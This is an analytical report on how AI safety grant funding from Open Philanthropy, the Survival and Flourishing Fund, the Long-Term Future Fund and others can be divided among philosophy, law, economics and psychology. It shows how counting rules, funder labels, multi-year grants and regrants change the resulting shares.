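The sample combines entries for the first half of 2025 from Open Philanthropy's database and Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which lists many of the same grants. We chose this period because Open Philanthropy stopped writing summaries for most grants soon afterwards. We included AI grants and AI-related field-building grants, and removed duplicates. We count entries rather than grants because some entries combine two or three grants.

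This partial search covers about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's public total of $409 million for 2025. A few entries may date from late 2024. Three came from a separate search for small disciplines and mixed grants, so both are probably overrepresented in the sample.

This report uses a copy of the Good Ventures database with 2,289 entries. An earlier copy had 2,259 and did not yet include an $8.3 million grant to the Center for a New American Security, the second-largest mixed grant in the sample.

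### The resulting ranges

One entry counts towards the lower bound for law, and one towards the lower bound for economics. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* lists $2,725,000 for research on AI governance and "legal alignment", which uses legal rules and methods to guide the behaviour of AI systems. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Transformative AI Summer Program* lists $165,000 for Philip Trammell to develop a summer course on the economics of transformative AI, mostly for graduate students. No entry in the sample identifies philosophy or psychology.

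The following entries count only towards the upper bounds:

| Mixed entry | Amount | Fields it might support |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, general support | $11,510,081 | all four |
| Center for a New American Security, AI programme | $8,324,325 | all four |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, three entries for general support | $6,795,207 | all four |
| Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | all four |
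| RAND, gift to spend at its president's discretion | $2,500,000 | all four |
| PIBBSS summer research fellowship | $1,686,290 | all four |
| Fellowships at the University of Chicago and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $594,728 | all four |
| Institute for Security and Technology, chip export controls | $240,597 | all four |
| Epoch AI, general support | $4,132,488 | economics |
| MIT, trends and impacts of AI and computing | $3,600,000 | economics |
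| InterACT Lab, two entries | $834,400 | psychology |

The largest of these, Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, is typical. It describes a think tank working on AI policy and standards, the governance of computing power, and international governance. Lawyers, economists and philosophers could all do that work, and a psychologist could study how officials or the public respond to it. The description gives no way to divide the $11.5 million among the four fields.

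The ranges are:

| Field | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | $0 | $37.1M | 0 to 33.6% |
| Law | $2.7M | $39.8M | 2.5 to 36.1% |
| Economics | $0.2M | $45.0M | 0.1 to 40.8% |
| Psychology | $0 | $37.9M | 0 to 34.4% |

The four upper bounds can't be added together because each includes the same $37.1 million. Philosophy could reach 33.6 percent only if every dollar given to the think tanks, governance centres and fellowships paid for philosophy, which is practically impossible. Counting each mixed grant once gives the combined maximum of 44 percent.

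The lower bound for law also needs care, because the Hebrew University grant was one of the three that came from the separate search. Dividing the grant by the whole $409 million for 2025 gives a safer minimum of 0.7 percent, since any other legal research in that year's portfolio would raise the figure.

### Narrowing the ranges

Small changes to the rules can change the upper bounds substantially. If we assume that the three policy institutes and RAND do not fund philosophy or psychology, philosophy's upper bound falls from 33.6 to 13.1 percent and psychology's from 34.4 to 13.9 percent. That assumption is reasonable for a count based on methods but could be wrong for one based on academic training, because people with philosophy degrees also work in AI policy.

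Rough estimates from the funder would help more. If Coefficient Giving said that law received less than 35 percent of each grant in the shared $37.1 million, the upper bound for law would fall from 36.1 to 14.2 percent. The funder would only need to place each grant in a band, as it did in 2020, without publishing any budgets.

How we classify training matters just as much. BlueDot Impact's $25.6 million is the largest entry in the sample, and we left it out of the upper bounds because BlueDot mainly runs courses. But BlueDot also makes grants to individuals, some of whom could be philosophers or lawyers. Counting the entry as a mixed grant would raise every upper bound by 23 percentage points.

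The upper bounds could also be too low. The sample includes a grant of $885,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research", which we classified as technical. If a philosopher led that work, the upper bound for philosophy would rise by 0.8 percentage points. Open Philanthropy has funded at least one philosopher under a similarly general description.

### Philosophy under other names

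The philosopher is Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois. Open Philanthropy gave $80,000 for his "research on AI alignment" without mentioning philosophy. It also gave $58,141 for his course "Computation and Humanity's Future", which it described as covering topics in computer science and philosophy. A coder who uses only these descriptions and splits the course evenly would assign about $29,000 to philosophy. A coder who uses Levinstein's department would assign all $138,141, nearly five times as much.

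Open Philanthropy filed the course under community-building, so a search limited to its AI label would miss the one grant whose text mentions philosophy. Such a search can also miss research grants. Open Philanthropy gave Rutgers University $26,675 for the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to write a paper on how quickly AI capabilities might advance, and filed the grant under capacity building.

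The clearest philosophy grant was $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, partly for its Philosophy Fellowship, which supported philosophers researching topics related to AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. The purpose line in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* mentions only the fellowship.

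| Rule for the grant | Amount for philosophy |
|---|---|
| Use only the purpose line | $1,433,000 |
| Divide the money evenly among the fellowship, workshop and prizes | $477,667 |
| Count only a stated amount for philosophy | $0 |

The fellowship probably cost more than the workshop or the prizes, so the even split is likely too low, while the full amount is certainly too high. The choice between them matters for any tally of 2023, when the grant was awarded, because $1.4 million is large compared with the other philosophy grants described here.

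Coefficient Giving lists 17 past grants for developing university courses, including courses on the philosophy of AI, the tools of economics, the psychology of effective altruism, and law and ethics in AI. It expected a typical grant to a mid-career academic to be about $30,000 to $50,000. At that size, the 17 grants would total roughly $500,000 to $850,000. Several of the courses are about effective altruism or longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions). Counting those would raise philosophy's share of a portfolio, but would require a broader definition of AI safety.

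### Legal research and legal tasks

Law is easier to find because grantees often mention it in their names or project titles. Good Ventures lists $19,783 for Gabriel Weil's legal research on AI governance at Touro University in New York. Open Philanthropy gave the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation, $75,000 for a summer fellowship in law and AI.

A search for "legal" also finds grants that belong to other disciplines. Open Philanthropy's *University of Minnesota — Legal Automation Benchmark* describes $74,132 for testing how well language models can automate legal tasks. The computer scientist Dongyeop Kang led the project. Our codebook assigns it to computer science because its method is to build a test for AI systems, even though its subject is law. If a tally contained only this grant and Weil's, a keyword rule would count $93,915 as law, 79 percent of it for the benchmark.

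The Legal Priorities Project also received $170,000 in general support in 2023. Longterm Wiki, a website that republishes funders' grant records, lists this grant under global catastrophic risks in *Legal Priorities Project — General Support* because the organisation studied both AI and biosecurity. A search of AI grants alone would therefore find $75,000 of the $245,000 total. Counting the whole general support grant would include legal research on biosecurity, while splitting it evenly between the two fields would attribute $85,000 to AI.

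Labels can also differ between copies of the same data. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* and *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* both have the broader label, although Open Philanthropy's own database lists them under AI risk. Keeping only the copied records labeled AI would remove $7.1 million of mixed grants from the sample and make every upper bound too low.

### Economics, computing and forecasts

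The classification of a single grant can make a large difference to the total for economics. Open Philanthropy gave $3.6 million for Neil Thompson's work at MIT on modelling the trends and impacts of AI and computing. Thompson has a master's degree in economics, but his research group is part of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. In 2020, Open Philanthropy counted an earlier MIT grant for his work as more than 90 percent governance.

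We left the $3.6 million grant out of the lower bound for economics because its description does not mention economics. If we counted all research on the impacts of technology as economics, the lower bound would rise from 0.1 to 3.4 percent. If we classified grants by department, the whole grant would count as computer science. Splitting it evenly between the two fields would raise the lower bound to 1.8 percent.

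Forecasting raises a similar problem because economists, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists all do it. General support for Epoch AI funds research on both the pace of AI progress and its economic effects, so it counts only towards the upper bound for economics. A stricter coder could classify the work as computer science because much of it measures trends in machine learning.

The Forecasting Research Institute is a larger case. Open Philanthropy gave it $10.08 million in general support but filed the grant under "Forecasting", so we left it out of the sample. The institute has worked on AI, including a $125,000 project to forecast the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but it also studies forecasting more generally. Its leaders include the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger. Adding the entire grant as a mixed entry would raise the upper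 bounds from 40.8 to 45.7 percent for economics and from 34.4 to 39.9 percent for psychology. If we treated forecasting as a topic with no fixed discipline, the grant would not raise either bound.

### Psychology and studies of people

Psychology funding is hard to identify because research on people is often part of a computing project. The InterACT Lab's work may include experiments with human participants, but its public grant descriptions list no budget for them. We therefore assigned nothing to psychology in the lower bound and the full $834,400 in the upper bound.

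A project's leaders can link it to a discipline that its description doesn't mention. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* describes a $517,693 grant for testing language models on data science tasks. One of the three leaders, Lucy Cheke, is a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Dividing the grant equally among the leaders would assign about $173,000 to psychology, but coding it by its description would assign it all to computer science. The description is better evidence of what the money bought unless Cheke's part used psychological methods.

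Fellowships can mix even more fields. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* describes a $1,686,290 grant supporting academics who study parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems (PIBBSS is short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). The money could go to psychologists, economists, philosophers or biologists, and a list of the fellows and their departments would mostly show how it was divided. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes academic research and fellowships as part of a fund separate from its main AI fund. A tally of the AI fund alone could therefore miss some of the grants most likely to support these fields.

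When computer scientists study moral psychology, the amount credited to psychology depends on which part of the project the codebook prioritizes. The three-way split used earlier for the $200,000 Duke project on moral judgement assigns $66,667 to psychology. If the codebook instead assigns every project that trains an AI system to computer science, psychology gets nothing, even though the Duke team's algorithm learned from people's moral ratings.

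### Decision theory across departments

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, belongs to philosophy, mathematics and economics. Our codebook puts arguments about rational choice under philosophy, but a coder who classifies work by method could put a proof about rational choice under mathematics.

Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* describes $342,645 for the mathematician Lionel Levine's research on AI alignment and safety, but does not specify decision theory. Suppose that both this grant and Levinstein's $80,000 research grant paid for work on decision theory. A subject rule would assign the combined $422,645 to philosophy, while a department rule would assign only Levinstein's $80,000 to it. If both researchers mainly wrote proofs, a method rule could assign the entire amount to mathematics.

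## Why do tallies of the same money disagree?

Two coders can agree on the discipline of every grant and still report different shares of funding for each discipline. They may include different grants or put the same grant in different years, or one may count money twice when it passes through two funders.

A reader of Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding forecast a total of $189 million for 2024, but McAleese's own count, made in January 2025, came to $111.2 million. About $50 million of the forecast was for AI companies' safety teams and a British government taskforce, which McAleese left out of the count. Another $25 million of the difference arose because the reader had expected the Future of Life Institute to give away $30 million, and McAleese later put the figure at $5 million.

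Leaving out the companies understates computer science's share, because nearly all of their safety spending pays for computer scientists. McAleese estimated separately that four companies' safety teams cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the size of each team by a typical salary, then roughly doubles it to cover taxes, offices and computing. If half of the $111.2 million went to computer science, adding the company teams would raise the field's share to 61 percent.

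University spending is even harder to tally. McAleese's estimates of what academia contributes from its own funds range from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low estimate covers only academics with ties to effective altruism, while the high one also includes other researchers whose work on subjects such as robustness might count as safety research.

### Which risks count

McAleese counts only work on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and leaves out nearer-term concerns. Each exclusion probably removes work from several fields:

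| Subject left out | Fields that lose money |
|---|---|
| Effects on jobs | economics, sociology |
| Fairness | computer science, law, philosophy |
| Privacy | law, computer science |
| Ethics | philosophy, computer science |
| Disinformation | political science, psychology, media studies |

The narrow definition probably excludes a larger fraction of the money in law, economics and philosophy than in computer science. But it excludes some computer science money too, since about two-thirds of the AI ethics papers in Silva's study appeared at technical conferences. Without a tally of the excluded grants, we can't be certain whether the narrow definition raises computer science's share, or by how much.

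A single funder's total can depend on how a tally defines AI safety. Manifund's table lists the OpenAI Foundation as giving nothing to AI safety in 2025. But according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), it awarded $40.5 million that December to 208 community organisations, as part of a programme to spread the benefits of AI. If Manifund's table included this money, it would make up about 7 percent of the new 2025 total. These grants mostly have no academic discipline, so every research field's share would shrink.

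Even a rule as simple as "leave out fairness" needs a definition. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a special track for fairness and another for freedom, each with its own evaluators. Depending on what we count, fairness received:

- $1.8 million, or 5 percent of the round, if we count what the fairness evaluators recommended
- $3.6 million, or 10 percent, if we count applications that targeted fairness only
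- $14.3 million, or 42 percent, if we count every application that targeted fairness, including those that also targeted freedom.

The last figure is much too broad to measure fairness research, because applicants could ask both tracks to consider them. The first is also doubtful, since evaluators often recommended applications from outside their own track. For example, the fairness evaluators recommended $170,000 for FAR AI, a technical research group. A coder would have to read the applications to classify the grants, but the fund does not publish them.

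New funds will raise more questions of this kind. EA Funds expects a small minority of its Transformative AI Fund's grants to go to subjects such as digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences. Philosophers do much of this work. A tally of everything the fund supports would include it, but one restricted to risks from advanced AI might not.

### How funders label their programmes

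Barnes's tally missed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, the programme that paid for much of Open Philanthropy's AI safety training. Under that programme, Open Philanthropy filed a grant of about $2.34 million to the training organisation ERA for two fellowship programmes on reducing risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance.

Open Philanthropy's programme *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited proposals in fields including alignment, governance, information security and the economics of AI. The funder expected many grants to combine research with training, although the programme was not mainly for direct research. A tally that excludes the whole programme therefore omits some research along with the courses and fellowships. This may affect economics most, because it has few other grants in the AI category.

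When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it turned its programmes into funds that outside donors could join and replaced its central grants database with a separate set of featured grants for each fund. Its capacity-building work is now split between the main AI fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund, though the team and what it does stayed the same. A fellowship that fell outside the AI category in 2024 could therefore fall inside it in 2026. Training would then seem to have gained a larger share of AI grants between the two years, and computer science a smaller one, even if the funder had supported the same projects in both.

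Including both funds avoids that problem but also counts money for other causes. Manifund estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending by adding the two funds' public grants. Coefficient Giving describes the GCR Opportunities Fund, which has given more than $400 million, as supporting work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The fund's $85.0 million for 2025 equals about a fifth of Manifund's total for that year, and some of it paid for general work on catastrophic risks. A careful tally would pick out the AI grants from both funds individually.

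### Five figures for one funder in 2024

Published figures for Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024 differ by a factor of six:

| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $28M | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | technical grants listed by October |
| $46M | Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter | technical safety over the whole year |
| about $50M | Open Philanthropy, early 2025 | money committed to technical research projects |
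| $63.6M | McAleese | published AI safety grants, apparently including governance |
| $168M | Coefficient Giving | commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |

The $50 million figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) and is close to the later $46 million. The difference may be due to rounding or a few reclassified grants. Barnes's $28 million tally stops in October. McAleese's figure has a wider scope but still depends on what the funder had published.

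Whether Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending rose or fell from 2023 to 2024 depends on which figures we compare. McAleese puts it at $46 million for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024, a rise of 38 percent. The 2026 genealogy also gives $46 million for 2023 but uses $28 million for 2024, a fall of 39 percent. McAleese's comparison is more reliable because it uses the same method for both years.

The choice of figure also affects the share for evaluations. Open Philanthropy reported spending roughly $25 million in 2024 on better benchmarks for AI agents, which is half of the $50 million for technical research. Barnes found a share of 68 percent for all evaluations, using ten months of grants. The full-year share for all evaluations could be somewhat higher than half, because evaluations include more than benchmarks for agents.

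Using the widest total, $168 million, makes the biggest difference to computer science's share. If all $46 million of the technical money went to computer scientists, they would have 100 percent of that money but only 27 percent of the $168 million. The rest of the $168 million would still need to be coded by discipline, and part of it would turn out to be computer science too.

These figures may omit some of the grants the organisation arranged, because it also advises donors other than Good Ventures and its database generally left out their grants. Open Philanthropy warned that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work". These other donors supplied about 15 percent of the money the organisation raised or directed across all causes in 2024. By 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, they supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed.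 If they prefer different kinds of AI work than Good Ventures does, a tally of the database will misstate the mix of work as well as the total.

### Itemised grants and annual totals

The genealogy has two totals for Open Philanthropy's whole history. The individual grants its author recorded add up to $176.8 million, while the funder's yearly totals add up to $304.5 million. The first total is lower because the author recorded only some of the grants, even though it continues into 2025 and the second stops at 2024.

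Replacing the first total with the second would raise philanthropy's share of the genealogy's money from 54 to 61 percent and lower government's from 44 to 38 percent. But the extra $127.7 million can't be sorted by discipline because yearly totals don't list recipients.

The two totals probably also differ in their mix of fields. For most years, the annual series appears to use a total for technical safety, which would leave out policy. The itemised list probably includes the $55 million for the Georgetown policy centre, which alone would be 31 percent of the $176.8 million. Someone who treated the list as a sample of Open Philanthropy's grants would estimate a far larger share for policy researchers than someone who used the annual series.

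For the Long-Term Future Fund, the genealogy's itemised grants exceed its annual totals instead, at $6.41 million compared with $3.64 million. Complete annual totals would be at least as large as the itemised grants, so these must be missing some years or some grants. Both figures are well below McAleese's estimate that the fund had spent about $10 million on AI safety.

### Funds that support several causes

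The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays for biosecurity, longevity and other work as well as AI. The tally of its 2025 round described earlier put between $28.2 million and $30.6 million of the $34.2 million total under AI. The best estimate is the midpoint, $29.4 million, which is equivalent to counting half of every mixed grant as AI. Mixed grants make up only 7 percent of the round, so splitting them differently would hardly change the result.

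The genealogy records $34.9 million for the same round, which matches the $34.92 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute. That was $0.59 million more than the $34.33 million the fund had recommended, because some organisations had already received more in early "speculation grants" than the evaluators finally recommended. The genealogy counts the whole amount as AI funding, which overstates the round's AI funding by $4.3 million to $6.8 million.

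The error grows over several years. The genealogy counts $144.0 million from the fund between 2020 and 2025. If the AI share had been at its 2025 level throughout, between $15 million and $26 million of that would have gone to other causes. The real amount is probably larger, because earlier rounds were probably more varied, according to the 2025 tally.

Counting this money puts biologists who work on pandemics in an AI safety portfolio. The 2025 round recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. That is more than half the size of the largest legal research grant found in Open Philanthropy's records for early 2025, so including it by mistake could make biology look like a significant discipline in AI safety.

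The fund's 2024 figures vary even more. McAleese counted $13.2 million for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million in recommendations from the main round and $19.86 million to be distributed. The genealogy has $24.0 million, which is $4.1 million more than the amount to be distributed. Some of that difference may come from a separate round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", listed in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. These are devices built into AI chips to enforce or verify rules about their use. Leaving that round out would remove money for hardware engineering, a field that hardly appears in the other records.

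### Pledges and payments

A recommended grant may never reach the recipient. In the 2025 round, $9.71 million of the $34.33 million depended on other donors giving first. This includes $0.88 million that the fund had previously awarded as speculation grants. The condition affected some recipients far more than others:

| Recipient | Recommended | Depends on matching | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
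| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | $0 | $1,635,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | $215,000 |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | $20,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | $696,000 | $60,000 |

The AI Policy Institute accounts for 33 percent of the money recommended for these four, but 85 percent when the matching pledges are excluded. PIBBSS's share falls to almost nothing, although its fellowship is one of the few grants that might support philosophers, psychologists and biologists. The full amounts show which work the evaluators wanted to support, but until the fund reports which recipients met their conditions, the unconditional money is a safer estimate of what they could spend.

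A pledge can far exceed the grants that follow, as it did for the FTX Future Fund, which closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The genealogy compares a launch pledge of about $160 million with $18.7 million in named AI safety grants. McAleese estimated about $32 million for February to August 2022, but warned that this would be too high if the fund had failed to pay many of the grants. McAleese left out later grants because recipients might have had to return money they received shortly before the bankruptcy.

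One of the FTX grants was $1.5 million for alignment theory research by Lionel Levine, the Cornell mathematician who also received $342,645 from Open Philanthropy. Counting both grants makes his funding more than five times as large as counting Open Philanthropy's alone. Mathematics receives so little AI safety funding that its total could depend more on whether FTX paid this one grant than on how a coder classifies all the others.

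Donations to a funder can also make tallies disagree. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, about twice what McAleese estimated Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI safety. McAleese left the donation out of the yearly chart. Counting it in 2021 would make the institute the largest source of money in the field, even though it had not yet given most of the money away. A tally by discipline should count the institute's grants when it makes them, because the money can't be assigned to a discipline until then.

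### Grants that last several years

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a three-year, $30 million grant for general support. The genealogy counts the full amount in 2017, where it makes up 69 percent of the funder's $43.2 million total. Spreading the grant evenly over its three years would lower the 2017 total to $23.2 million and OpenAI's share to 43 percent. Because OpenAI was a machine learning laboratory, computer science's share for 2017 depends heavily on whether the grant is counted all at once or spread out.

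Spreading another large grant over several years could put governance ahead of technical safety in 2023. The genealogy lists $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety that year. If we spread the Georgetown centre's five-year, $55 million grant evenly over 2019 to 2023, governance gets another $11 million in 2023, for a total of $29.4 million.

Technical safety also has multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021. Counting a fifth of that grant in 2023 would bring technical safety to $26.8 million for the year, still behind governance. Other multi-year grants could put it ahead again, so anyone who spreads one grant over its term has to spread them all. Many public entries don't give the length of the grant, so it makes sense to report the full amounts as well.

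Differences in grant length also affect comparisons within a year. Coefficient Giving approved more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Redwood, a technical laboratory, therefore gets at least $35 million a year and Epoch about $22.7 million, so Redwood receives 61 percent of the pair's annual money. Epoch's new economics programmes would look smaller in a yearly tally than in a tally of total awards.

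### Large grants and small ones

Funders make grants of very different sizes. McAleese's figures for AI safety grants are:

| Funder | Median grant | Average grant |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $257,000 | $1.67M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | $274,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $25,000 | no figure |

At Open Philanthropy, the average grant is more than six times the median because a few very large grants raise the average.

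Combining such different funders widens the gap between shares by number and shares by money. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout figures imply an average grant of about $43,000 across all its causes. An average Open Philanthropy grant is as large as 39 of these. In a portfolio of those 40 grants, each funder would supply half the money, but the Long-Term Future Fund would supply 97.5 percent of the grants. The fund often supported individuals changing careers or working independently. If those people came from a wider range of fields than the staff of large laboratories, counting grants would make AI safety look more varied than counting dollars would.

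### Money that passes through several funders

About 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, about half from direct donations, and the rest from other institutions. Adding the fund's total to Open Philanthropy's would count Open Philanthropy's contribution twice.

To correct the total, we subtract every grant that one funder in the portfolio made to another:

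corrected total = all grants − grants between funders in the portfolio

Adding funders' totals together counts the same money twice if one funder gives it to another that has already passed it on. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and gave out $6.67 million. Adding these figures gives $9.77 million, but grantees received only $6.67 million.

McAleese removed the payments to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total and kept the fund's own grants. Doing the reverse would give the same overall total but would be worse for a tally by discipline. Open Philanthropy's payment can't be assigned to a discipline until the fund spends it, whereas the fund's list briefly describes each project. Keeping the fund's grants also lets a tally exclude money for other causes. McAleese estimated that about two-thirds of the fund's 2023 grants were for AI safety, so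 roughly $1 million of that year's $3.1 million probably went elsewhere.

The correction is harder when several donors pool their money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund received support from four AI companies, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn. The genealogy lists the fund's $9.2 million as corporate money. Adding the foundations' own grant lists would count part of that money again as philanthropy. The announcement doesn't give each donor's contribution, so an outsider can't subtract the right amount without finding it in the donors' records.

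Government programmes can also include philanthropic money, which a tally may count twice. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for research on safe learning systems over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. The programme covered subjects such as interpretability and the detection of unusual inputs, so counting the $5 million under both funders would overstate the computer science total. The genealogy's author flagged this overlap in the data.

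A funder sometimes credits the same payment differently in two totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already paid, in an earlier round, some grants that a related programme, Lightspeed Grants, later recommended. The fund credited that money to Lightspeed in the total recommended, but to itself or its sister company in the total expected to be distributed. Anyone who combined one programme's figure from the first total with another's from the second could count the money twice or miss it.

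Such chains may become longer. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking programme that began in 2026, got its initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. A dollar could go from Open Philanthropy to the Long-Term Future Fund, then to Lightcone Commons, then to a researcher, and all three funders' lists would include it.

Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row of its table, but thinks this doesn't change the overall picture much. That is reasonable when one funder expects to give $1 billion, but counting a single $1 million regrant twice could noticeably raise the share of a field like law or philosophy.

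### One portfolio under four rules

The invented portfolio below has six entries, all dated to the same year. The fund in the fifth row passes all its money to the philosophy project in the sixth row.

| Recipient | Discipline | Amount | Length | Funder's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment laboratory | machine learning | $6.0M | 3 years | AI |
| Law school | law | $0.8M | 1 year | AI |
| Treaty research group | political science | $1.2M | 1 year | AI |
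| Training course | none | $2.0M | 1 year | capacity building |
| Regranting fund | unknown | $1.0M | 1 year | AI |
| Philosophy project | philosophy | $1.0M | 1 year | AI |

We leave out the payment to the regranting fund because the philosophy project already accounts for it. That leaves five grants worth $11 million. The discipline of each one is now settled, and only the counting rule changes:

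| Rule | Total | Machine learning | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full value of every grant | $11M | 54.5% | 7.3% |
| First year's money only | $7M | 28.6% | 11.4% |
| Full value, AI label only | $9M | 66.7% | 8.9% |
| Number of grants | 5 grants | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The first rule suits a donor who wants to know what funders have committed. The second is better for estimating how much work the money supports in a given year, and the third for describing one programme's budget. A lawyer deciding whether to apply might prefer the fourth, which shows that one award in five went to a law school.

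Mistakes with regrants are harder to see. Counting both the regranting fund and the philosophy project would raise the total to $12 million and lower machine learning's share from 54.5 to 50 percent. Counting only the fund would leave the total and machine learning's share correct, but philosophy's 9.1 percent would be classed as unknown.
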